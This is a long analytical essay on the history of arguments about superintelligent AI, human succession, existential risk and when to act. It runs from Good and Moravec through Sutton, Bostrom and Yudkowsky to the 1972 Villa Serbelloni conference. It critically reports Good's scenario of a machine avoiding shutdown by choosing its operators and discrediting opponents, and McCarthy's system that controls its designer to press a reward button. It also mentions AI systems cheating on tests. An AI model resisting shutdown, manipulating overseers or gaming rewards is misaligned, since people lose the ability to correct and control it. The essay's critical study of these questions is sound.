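Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone* goes much further. It argues that the best thing for people, and for the rest of life on Earth, would be to build intelligent machines and then "usher in our own extinction". Good considered only people. Counting other animals strengthens the case, because the suffering of farm animals might bring the present total of well-being below zero, but people can stop mistreating animals without dying out.

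Moravec expected machines to develop consciousness comparable with a human's. Minsky dismissed philosophers who thought machines would always lack some vital ingredient, which he called a "magical spark that has no detectable properties". He thought people who saw a machine change its approach whenever it got stuck would certainly believe it was conscious.

They might believe it and be wrong. Leithauser noticed that Moravec first used "pain", in quotation marks, for the messages a robot gets when it is in trouble, then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots and people felt the same thing. Such a message interrupts what the robot is doing, as pain does in people, but this does not show that the robot feels pain. Many AI systems now try another approach when they get stuck, and researchers still disagree about whether any of them is conscious. If people handed the world over to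 machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

Conscious machines might also suffer. Moravec wanted to keep the robots of the 21st century in "disenfranchised bondage", and he thought engineers could build them to enjoy it. The future he described belongs in the middle column of the table only if engineers succeed in doing so.

### Sutton, Patel and the question of consent

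Succession still has prominent defenders. David A. Price called them the "cheerful apocalyptics" in an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, which Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price considers theirs a "niche position in the AI world", but an influential one. He includes Google co-founder Larry Page, who argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that the best minds should win. In 2015, Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for worrying about humanity in particular.

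People can refuse to be replaced without believing their species is superior, just as a family doesn't have to give up its house to a cleverer family that would make better use of it.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) associates Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil with a "techno-utopian dream" in which technology frees the mind from the body. Thelot draws on a study by Robert Geraci that compares such hopes with religious ones. The comparison helps explain why people find the idea attractive, but it does not show that the prediction is wrong.

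Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who received the Turing Award in 2025, has given the most detailed recent defence of succession. That September he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable. He gave four reasons: nobody can impose a single view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

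However, governments can restrict a technology without sharing a view of the world. Almost all of them have joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, though they agree on little else. Intelligence also does not always bring power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not get to decide how to use it. Sutton could reply that people came to dominate the other apes through intelligence, and that superintelligent machines would have a comparable advantage over people. That advantage would make succession likely if anyone built such machines, but it would not be a reason to welcome succession.

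Sutton has a separate argument for that, which resembles Fredkin's. He counts four great stages of the universe: stars, planets, life and now designed beings. He thinks people should be proud to have started the fourth. Parents can produce intelligent children without understanding intelligence, but engineers who understand it can change it deliberately. He also gave a talk on the subject that year, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*. But engineers understand today's AI systems much less well than the word "design" suggests. They design the training, and often have to run experiments on the finished system to find out what it has learned.

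Sutton said that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring. Patel answered that kinship would not be reason enough to hand over power, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want a generation of them in power. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over the world and that its present state is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

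Patel then used the comparison with children to support more control over AI. He said that good parents do not plan their children's careers, but they do teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values everyone can agree on, but he accepted that people should try to make change voluntary.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable. If the most intelligent beings will take power whatever anyone wants, people who would rather stay in charge have no way to refuse. Parents also choose to have a child, while a few companies are building the machines that might succeed everyone. Minsky met reluctance when he tried out his ideas on several audiences in the 1990s. At least three quarters of the listeners seemed to think human lives were already too long. He found this worrying and wondered whether people so resigned to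 death might be dangerous. In the same essay he asked who should decide what the mind-children would be like, but did not answer.

The comparison with children also depends on a shared upbringing. Children spend nearly twenty years among people, need the same food and air as their parents, and usually don't take away their parents' homes or right to vote. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them more in common with people than Moravec's robots would have had. But a model can learn a great deal about honesty from that writing without becoming honest.

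## Claims that humanity's survival was at stake

Good and Moravec both saw a danger that machines would replace people, but both argued at some point for building them anyway. They thought that humanity, or at least its culture, might not survive without them.

### Utopia or extermination

In a lecture for IBM in December 1958, Good wrote that once machines had taken over science and technology, the result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good worked for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service at the time, and most of his lecture was about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a simple learning network. His remarks on utopia and extermination came just before the list of references.

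He also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so people would have very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore recommended more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

This advice conflicts with his own premise that machines below the critical size are not really useful. People would not learn from such machines what is coming. A long series of weak programs could even lead them to expect little, as the robots and language programs of the early 1970s did.

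Good did not explain in 1958 how engineers could give a machine the aim of serving people. In a 1982 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he observed that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years. He wrote that one approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the solutions, including what an ethical machine should do. But people could rely on the answer only if the machine already had the aim of helping them, which is what they would be trying to achieve.

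Writers still often present AI's future as a choice between two extremes. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* article, asked in its subtitle whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

### "The survival of man"

Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not defend this sentence directly. The closest he came was to remark that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", which is a weaker claim because humanity might also survive without the machine. To show that survival depends on it, he also needed to show that humanity would probably perish without it and that nothing else would save humanity.

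The Cold War made the first of these easy to believe. Good based the paper on talks, one of which he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. He finished a draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly in May 1964. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

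*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from *Our Final Invention* (2013) by the documentary film-maker James Barrat, suggests that Good thought only better thinking could save people from the arms race, pollution and war. Machines had helped to defeat Germany when Good worked at Bletchley Park, so he might well have hoped that a cleverer machine could help again.

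This is plausible, but it is Barrat's inference. The passage on the machine's value mentions only problems that "microbes and men" had created, and does not name nuclear war. Barrat also lists Kennedy's assassination among the events that might have influenced Good, but Kennedy died seven months after Good finished the first draft. The 1962 essay is better evidence that Good already connected such machines with the Cold War, because in it he imagined American and Russian machines joining together.

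Even if nuclear war was likely, the machine might have come too late to help, since Good forecast only that it would be built by the end of the century. Until then, people would have to rely on other means of survival, such as treaties, telephone lines between leaders and luck. Humanity survived the Cold War without the machine, but this does not prove that the danger was small. If the chance of a fatal war had been 1% a year, humanity would still have had a 76% chance of surviving from 1964 to the end of 1991.

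In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz repeated the claim with less certainty, writing that humanity's survival "may depend" on building the machine early. He immediately added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant.

### Good changes his mind

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a short biography. Writing in the third person, he quoted the opening of the 1965 paper, noted that he had written it during the Cold War, and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He argued that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings".

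Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and longtime friend, and asked whether Good had ever talked about the intelligence explosion. She remembered that he had changed his mind, and later found a copy of the biography among his papers. Her memory and Good's own text are good evidence that he changed his mind, but they give little indication of when or how firmly. Good wrote "suspects," which is a cautious word, especially from a statistician who spent his career working with degrees of belief.

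Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist, so the change seemed like a complete reversal. But Good had mentioned extermination in 1958, and in 1965 he wrote that the human race might become redundant. By 1998 he had become more pessimistic about a danger he had recognised for forty years. His reason resembles Cade's argument about a race between countries. If Good was right about competition, a government that builds the machine early to protect its people may only speed up the race.

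### Moravec's case for pressing ahead

Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and he thought that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988) that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he asked why anyone should "rush headlong" into an era of such machines. He answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will hit the Earth or the sun will expand, and that a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture is better at detecting and dealing with such dangers.

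He also observed that larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough can become able to survive each size of disaster before one that large occurs. He concluded that such a culture has "a finite chance of surviving forever", meaning a chance greater than zero.

The mathematics supports him. Suppose a culture has a 10% chance of being destroyed in each century. Its chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%. After fifty centuries it is about half of one per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if the culture grows strong enough to halve the danger every century, the chances of destruction are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Its chance of surviving all of them is

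0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81,

however many centuries pass. A culture that stays the same will eventually perish, while one that keeps growing may not.

This argument supports growth in the long run, but not Moravec's case for hurrying. An asteroid as large as the one that ended the age of dinosaurs hits the Earth perhaps once in a hundred million years, so waiting a thousand years to build safer machines would mean accepting roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an impact. The sun will not make the Earth uninhabitable for hundreds of millions of years. People have also survived natural dangers for about 300,000 years, which would have been very unlikely if those dangers had a substantial chance of killing everyone each century.

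Viruses are a better reason to hurry, particularly now that people can alter them. The most urgent dangers are ones that people create, and more powerful technology can reduce these dangers or make them worse.

Moravec also wanted to save human culture, which he thought could continue without human beings. By his argument, it would be a success if machines replaced humanity and then deflected every asteroid. Good's 1965 sentence was about the survival of people, so Moravec's argument supports it only if one also assumes that the machines would protect people.

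### What a small chance justifies

Good also put a monetary value on an ultraintelligent machine in his 1965 paper. Somebody had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good thought the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", though he doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, £100 million, to build it. With these figures, the project would break even if its chance of success were one in a billion.

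A megakeynes was more than 100,000 times the world's yearly output. Good used the figure to express the enormous value of humanity's survival. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be hugely negative. If so, the same calculation would justify spending £100 million to reduce the chance that somebody builds it by one in a billion.

Five years later Good made a similar argument that even if there was only a small chance of the ultraintelligent machine arriving soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He did not say how likely the machine was to cause extinction if it came.

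If the chance of early arrival is 10%, and an early machine would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is 1%. About 3.7 billion people were alive in 1970, so the expected loss is 37 million lives. This looks like a strong reason for caution.

If there is a 1% chance that the machine arrives early and prevents a nuclear war that would otherwise have killed everyone, the expected gain is 37 million lives, which looks like an equally strong reason for haste. If both estimates are right, they cancel out. If one of them should have been 2%, the case it supports is stronger by 37 million expected lives. The stakes are the same on both sides, so their size cannot settle the matter, and someone has to argue for the probabilities.

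Good's own conclusion was more modest, and this problem doesn't undermine it. Suppose people think building the machine is equally likely to save an average of 37 million lives or to lose an average of 37 million. Building it without research would then save no lives on average. But if research could reveal which is true, they would build the machine only if it would save lives. That would save 37 million lives half the time and lose none the other half, so the research would save 18.5 million lives on average. Even if it had only one chance in a hundred of finding the answer, it would save 185,000 on average. High stakes on both sides make it more important to think about the machine, even when they give no reason to hurry or to stop.

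Estimates of expected deaths are much less reliable when the probabilities are very small. One chance in a million of losing all 3.7 billion people alive in 1970 is an expected loss of 3,700 lives, while one chance in a billion is an expected loss of about four. Nobody at the time could tell which probability was closer to the truth.

### Safety or speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should care more about safety than speed, even if they have very large hopes for technology. By safety he meant the probability that people eventually settle the universe. Large hopes for technology also seem to be a reason to hurry, because with advanced technology an enormous number of people could live happily in the part of the universe that humanity can reach, and each year of delay means that many of those lives never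 happen.

His reason was that the future could be extremely long. If people can use the universe's resources for a billion years, a delay of one year wastes about a billionth of the opportunity. Extinction wastes all of it, so adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction is as bad as a delay of ten million years. A utilitarian should therefore accept a very long delay in exchange for a small gain in safety.

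This is a strong reply to impatience, but it does not answer Good or Moravec, who thought that building the machine early might be the safest course because it would protect people from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the risk from AI with those other dangers. Delaying superintelligence leaves more time for other threats, such as engineered diseases, to destroy humanity. The paper concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the others, and tends to increase it if not.

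An example shows when the rule works. Suppose building the machine now has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but a safe machine would remove every other threat. Until a safe machine exists, the other threats have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. The table compares building the machine now with waiting ten years.

| Effect of each year of waiting on the risk from AI | Chance of survival if people build now | Chance if they wait ten years |
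|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.5 percentage points | 90% | 94.1% |
| Falls by 0.05 points | 90% | 89.6% |
| Stays the same | 90% | 89.1% |
| Rises by 0.2 points | 90% | 87.1% |

In all four rows, the present risk from AI is ten times the other risks over a decade, yet waiting helps only in the first. With these numbers, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.09 points. How people use the time therefore matters more than the size of the initial risk. The rule is still a reasonable guide, because a large risk usually leaves more room for improvement.

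The risk from AI could also rise during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives war and a "hardware overhang" as possible causes. An overhang occurs when computers keep improving but AI software does not, so a better program written later can immediately run on a huge amount of computing power. Good had wanted to work on AI early for a similar reason, to avoid a sudden change.

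Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) that an AI with the right goals could help people with every other global risk, while one with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. He also warned that faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding how it works, but no easier to give it good goals. On this view, delaying AI is useful only if understanding of it improves faster than hardware.

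Yudkowsky wanted people to ask which technologies should come first, because they probably could not abandon any of them completely. He admitted that nobody could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe from past records, the way astronomers can for asteroid impacts. But he thought this made such catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". That is right if it means that people cannot dismiss the danger, but the lack of records makes it just as hard to show that the probability is high.

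### Futures between the extremes

All these calculations leave out futures that are neither utopia nor extermination. Good wrote in 1965 that the machines would create social problems and might also solve them, and that people would fear and respect them and perhaps even love them, which could describe such a future. For example, AI might make most people richer while a few companies gain too much power, or cure some diseases while putting many people out of work.

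Ignoring such futures can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a world government could enforce a complete ban on dangerous AI, but would probably become a permanent dictatorship. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Value | Chance without the ban | Chance with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopia | 100 | 5% | 5% |
| An ordinary future | 50 | 85% | 73% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 10 | 5% | 20% |
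| Extinction | 0 | 5% | 2% |
| **Average value** | | **48** | **43.5** |

Someone who considers only utopia and extinction will favour the ban, because it more than halves the chance of extinction without lowering the chance of utopia. But across all four outcomes in the table, the ban makes the future worse on average. A ban without the dictatorship could easily make it better. Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly avoids the mistake of considering only utopia and extinction, because it includes permanent and drastic losses short of extinction.

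People who expect one of the two extremes can reply that a middle outcome would not last. If one machine becomes far more powerful than everyone else, its goals will determine what happens, and it is hard to imagine them being only partly achieved. This reply assumes an intelligence explosion that leaves one machine far ahead. If many systems improve gradually under different owners, people will have more chances to correct mistakes, and a mixed outcome is more likely.

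Most AI researchers seem to expect a mixed outcome. The late-2023 survey asked them to divide probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest recent case for a middling future in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They recommend making society more resilient, for instance with better defences against cyberattacks, because this is useful whether or not AI becomes extremely powerful.

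### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky no longer treats AI as a remedy that people could safely build soon. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that human extinction is the predictable result if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that companies train AI systems instead of designing them in detail. Training rewards a system for behaving well, but does not determine what goals it will pursue when it has new options. Evolution, for example, shaped people to spread their genes, but people invented contraception. The two think a superintelligence would similarly end up with strange goals, use the Earth's resources to pursue them and easily defeat anyone who resisted. They want an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence,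 with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, because engineers can test, inspect and retrain an AI system. He also argued that a system with somewhat wrong goals would not necessarily try to take over the world. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the book's argument depended on a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defended. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems.

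The cases of AI systems that cheated on tests support both sides to some extent. They show that training can produce behaviour that the engineers did not want, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But researchers noticed the cheating and could study it, as their critics would expect. It is still unclear whether people would notice it in a system much cleverer than they are.

Others want to delay superintelligence without claiming that it would certainly kill everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Amodei's position was closer to the one Good took in 1965. He said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while his company kept building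 more powerful systems in the hope of great benefits.

Bostrom has since made an argument for moving faster. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. Suppose a person can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,000 years with a safe one. Even with a 50% chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it gives that person 500 years on average. Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, people should develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

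Bostrom's answer differs from the one he gave in 2003 largely because he considers different people. *Astronomical Waste* gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live, so even a small risk to the distant future outweighed any benefit of speed. In the newer paper, he considers only people who already exist, and for an eighty-year-old, a twenty-year delay may be as bad as extinction.

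## Early disputes over responsibility and when to act

In the early 1970s a few researchers asked what they owed the public and whether they needed to act on it yet. Bostrom's arguments about timing instead concern when people should build superintelligence.

### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

Donald Michie began planning a conference on the subject in 1970. After almost two years of correspondence, the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, its conference centre on Lake Como. Most of what historians know about the meeting comes from Powell.

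At first Michie planned to discuss only dangers. In April 1971 he promised "some very startling social repercussions" and listed "displacement from employment, undermining the human intellectual self-image, military dangers". His original title was *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*. By the time the group met, he had changed it to *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*, and the programme covered benefits as well as threats. Researchers who discuss their responsibility may have to conclude that they should stop some of their work, but they can discuss implications without reconsidering their own plans.

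The original title suited the paper that Michie used to win over the foundation. Its author, the psychologist Richard Gregory, had helped to found Michie's department but did not go to Lake Como. Gregory thought the most important questions were about the ethics of responsibility. He argued that nobody could decide whether to use a machine as a judge by measuring its results, because the question was a moral one. He also warned that "important effects arise from completely unnoticed origins". Horse-drawn buses, for instance, had led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and people there fell ill.

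Besides Michie and McCarthy, the participants were Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". McCarthy had moved to Stanford ten years earlier and wrote to Michie on its letterhead that April, though Powell places him at MIT.

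Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended. He insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the participants' wives, and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion. Olson wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well as "computerologists".

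Michie handed out the same questionnaire on the first and last days of the five-day discussion. He asked when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, with answers from five to fifty years. He also asked whether they would enhance people's intellectual and cultural life or cause it to atrophy, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "take-over". Powell does not report whether anyone's answers changed.

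The 67 computer scientists in Michie's published survey answered the same questionnaire. Michie reported that about half of those who answered the question on takeover called the risk "negligible", while most of the others called it "substantial" and a few "overwhelming". He gave no exact counts, and "substantial" could mean anything from a few per cent to an even chance. Even so, nearly half of those who answered saw a serious risk in the success of their own field. Many probably thought the risk was far off, since most expected human-level machines to take fifty years or more.

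Green's outline of the discussion at the villa lists several dangers. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because nobody could understand such complex systems. Computers might help "political megalomaniacs", or give democratic governments better ways to watch, persuade and coerce their citizens. Michie's article describes how a city might lose control of its computers. Engineers would gradually connect the ones that ran its electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals, and later give them the ability to plan. The residents would then depend on a system that no one fully understood or controlled.

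The group also listed benefits, including a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, help for artists and composers, and an "overwhelming" contribution to science. Michie hoped that intelligent factories would bring back the variety of handmade goods. The participants could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with computers into "mixed societies".

To prevent a loss of control, they suggested auditing computer programs, teaching people how to use intelligent systems, and developing programs that could interpret other programs. To stop megalomaniacs, they suggested that the state control access to large databases, though this would not help much if a megalomaniac already ran the state.

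At the end they all signed a cautious statement. They agreed that computers and automation were having increasingly important social consequences, but they thought machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". They did not commit to any further work.

Michie wanted to continue and asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little support for it. He tried to arrange another meeting on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By then he was looking for help outside his field and invited the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams.

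### Why the group chose to wait

Powell calls the group's claim that it was too early "disingenuous". She argues that threats to funding helped motivate the claim, as did a belief that AI would help solve the problems it caused. Michie knew by early 1972 that Lighthill's report on British AI research was likely to hurt his department. Lighthill dated the report July 1972, a month after the conference. It would be understandable if Michie, while defending his budget, no longer wanted a meeting solely about the harm his work might do.

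This explains the change of programme well, but it explains the decision to wait less well. Michie had the most to lose from Lighthill's report, yet he kept asking for more meetings after it came out. The employees of Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi and the American academics did not depend on British research grants, but Michie could not keep them interested. Powell acknowledges that historians need more research to find out how the two motives combined in each participant.

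McCarthy's position is the best documented. In April 1972 he told Michie what he planned to say at the conference. He thought people could probably make computers more intelligent than themselves in every way, but that this might take five years or 500, because it still required fundamental discoveries. Once a machine equalled a person, he thought, the next generation of computers would make it much more intelligent. He speculated freely here, although Powell quotes him as saying that it was "too early to speculate". Her source for that quotation is a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, which is less reliable than his own words. Boden also wrote that McCarthy refused to attend the conference, which Powell shows to be wrong.

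He thought policy could wait, because people who understood AI well enough to produce it would know much more about the consequences of each policy and could also ask the machine. He doubted that the conference would be useful and warned Michie, "We may just waste each other's time."

McCarthy also described a danger that AI researchers still worry about. Engineers might build a system that improved itself in ways they did not understand. If they programmed it to get its designer to press a reward button, it might find this easier to do "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He thought, correctly, that the systems of this kind that existed in 1972 were too primitive to be dangerous.

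The belief seems sincere, since someone whose main aim was to protect his field probably wouldn't volunteer that a machine might end up controlling its designer. But it was also convenient, because it allowed everyone at the villa to continue their research unchanged.

The group was wrong, however, if it meant that nobody could yet do anything useful about any of the dangers on its list. In 1973 Sweden passed the first national data protection law, which addressed part of the group's worry about large databases. It is much harder to think of a 1973 law that would have reduced the risk of a machine takeover.

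### Good's association

Two years before the conference, Good had proposed an association to study the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, a proposal he mentions in the abstract of his 1970 paper. He set 1980 as the deadline for discussing the safeguards, four years before the earliest date he then expected such a machine.

Good also showed that such an association could do useful work without a machine to study. Some people had suggested switching off the machine's power if it tried to take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a passage in which Good explained how the machine might avoid being switched off. It could recommend its own operators, suggest that they be well paid, and pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks".

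The details are fanciful, but by reasoning alone Good had found a real weakness in the plan. A switch protects people only if someone is able and willing to use it, and a clever machine might influence who that is.

Michie gave the Serbelloni group the 1965 paper by his close friend Good. The group did not set up an association, but in 1981 computer scientists in Palo Alto started one, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Its main concern was the danger of relying on computers in nuclear war.

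### Weizenbaum and his critics

Michie also gave the group an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was shocked that people so readily confided in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped computers could treat patients.

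In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Weizenbaum mocked the typical essay on the subject, which praises everything computers have done and then warns of certain problems. He complained that such essays trusted computer scientists to protect everyone else. He was more concerned about side effects, especially on "man's image of himself". According to *The Limits of Computation*, he also foresaw that a computer's decisions would be hard to contest because humans would no longer take responsibility for them.

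According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, that computers should not do certain things and scientists should not do certain kinds of research. McCarthy had once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He believed people should not give a computer a judge's job even if it could do it.

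Suppose judges correctly predict in 70 out of 100 cases whether a prisoner will commit another crime, and a program does so in 80. A prisoner kept in jail because of the program's wrong prediction asks who made the decision. The judge says he followed the program, the programmer says it learned from past cases, and the company says the judge was free to ignore it. The program is still better than the judges for prisoners as a group and for possible victims. But nobody will accept responsibility for keeping this prisoner in jail, and raising the program's accuracy to 90 out of 100 would not change that.

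This is the strongest part of Weizenbaum's case, but it does not require a complete ban. A judge could take the program's advice and remain responsible for the decision, as long as he actually makes it. Weizenbaum also thought that a machine without a human life could not understand people well enough to judge them. That may be true, but if it is a prediction about machines' performance, better machines could prove it wrong.

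McCarthy wrote a hostile review, arguing that Weizenbaum was using computers to support social critics, such as Lewis Mumford, who thought the scientific worldview was morally wrong. He also complained that the book made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He stood by his question about judges, provided it referred to what people could eventually tell a computer.

McCarthy added that the book owed much to the politics of the "new left". Weizenbaum's politics had no bearing on whether anyone should be held responsible for a computer's decision. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum compared the "new left" label to "pinko" and "commie", which Americans had recently used to discredit people. Two days later, McCarthy challenged him to a debate in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976).

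Michie also rejected the book. He wrote that a scientist who believed, as he did, that reason and knowledge were on balance forces for good would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". Yet both men worried about programs that nobody could understand and about people's image of themselves, and Powell notes that socialist politics influenced both. They disagreed mainly about whether more science was part of the remedy. In 1984 they argued about AI on British television, and Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, thought neither had used his time very effectively.

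Other AI researchers were more sympathetic. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Buchanan thought that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria". In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Benjamin Kuipers of MIT thought the book raised important concerns, but that its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers obscured those concerns.

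Weizenbaum's book described how computers at the Pentagon had turned genuine reports of secret bombing in Cambodia into false ones. Because this had already happened and had required no machine intelligence, nobody could tell him that it was too early to worry.

### The argument that it was too early

McCarthy's reasons for waiting, together with the group's statement, suggest an argument with four premises:

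1. Machines that could escape human control are probably a long way off.
2. By the time people can build them, they will know much more about them.
3. Until then, people can do little that would help.
4. Once they know enough, they will still have time to act.

If all four are true, people lose nothing by leaving policy until later.

In 1972 nobody could be sure that such machines were far off, though it was reasonable to think so. McCarthy's own range of estimates began at five years, and more than a quarter of the scientists who gave a date in the survey expected human-level machines within twenty years.

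Early work helps more when it does not assume a particular kind of machine. The Serbelloni group mostly worked on programs that reasoned with explicit symbols. As Powell points out, many of the harms they predicted came later from neural networks, a method they had not considered. Detailed rules for the programs of 1972 would therefore have been largely useless. But Good's point about the off switch and Weizenbaum's question about who is responsible apply to any intelligent machine, so people could work on both without waiting for better machines.

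McCarthy expected knowledge to come in time because he thought researchers would understand intelligence first and then write programs from that understanding. He recognised that people might instead build a self-improving system without understanding its improvements, and said this could be dangerous unless they took precautions. AI companies have since come much closer to this second approach, training their systems instead of designing them in detail. By McCarthy's own reasoning, this change made the case for waiting much weaker.

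A decision to wait is safer if people also agree on what would end the wait and who will watch for it. The Serbelloni group said only that machine intelligence had to develop to a "significant degree", which is a vague threshold, and nobody had the job of noticing when it was reached.

Whether people still have time to act depends on how long the safeguards take. Suppose they learn what they need to know five years before a dangerous machine arrives. If the safeguards then take three years to develop, waiting has done no harm. If the safeguards take eight years, perhaps because many governments have to agree, they will be three years late. Starting six years earlier would have avoided this, even if half of the early work had turned out to be useless, because the other half would have saved three years.

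In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Gregory's buses are an example. No one could have told from looking at a bus that people would fall ill in badly drained valleys, but draining the valleys would have been much cheaper before anyone built houses there.

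McCarthy's suggestion that people ask the machine about policy comes too late to avoid this problem, because someone must build the machine first and may by then be competing with others to use it.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In August 2026, Michie's son Jonathan published *Why the threat from the rampaging AI machine went ignored* in response to Jill Lepore, a Harvard professor who had asked why nobody listened to early warnings about AI. He reminded readers of the 1972 conference at Villa Serbelloni. Part of the answer to Lepore's question is that the conference participants had agreed to wait.

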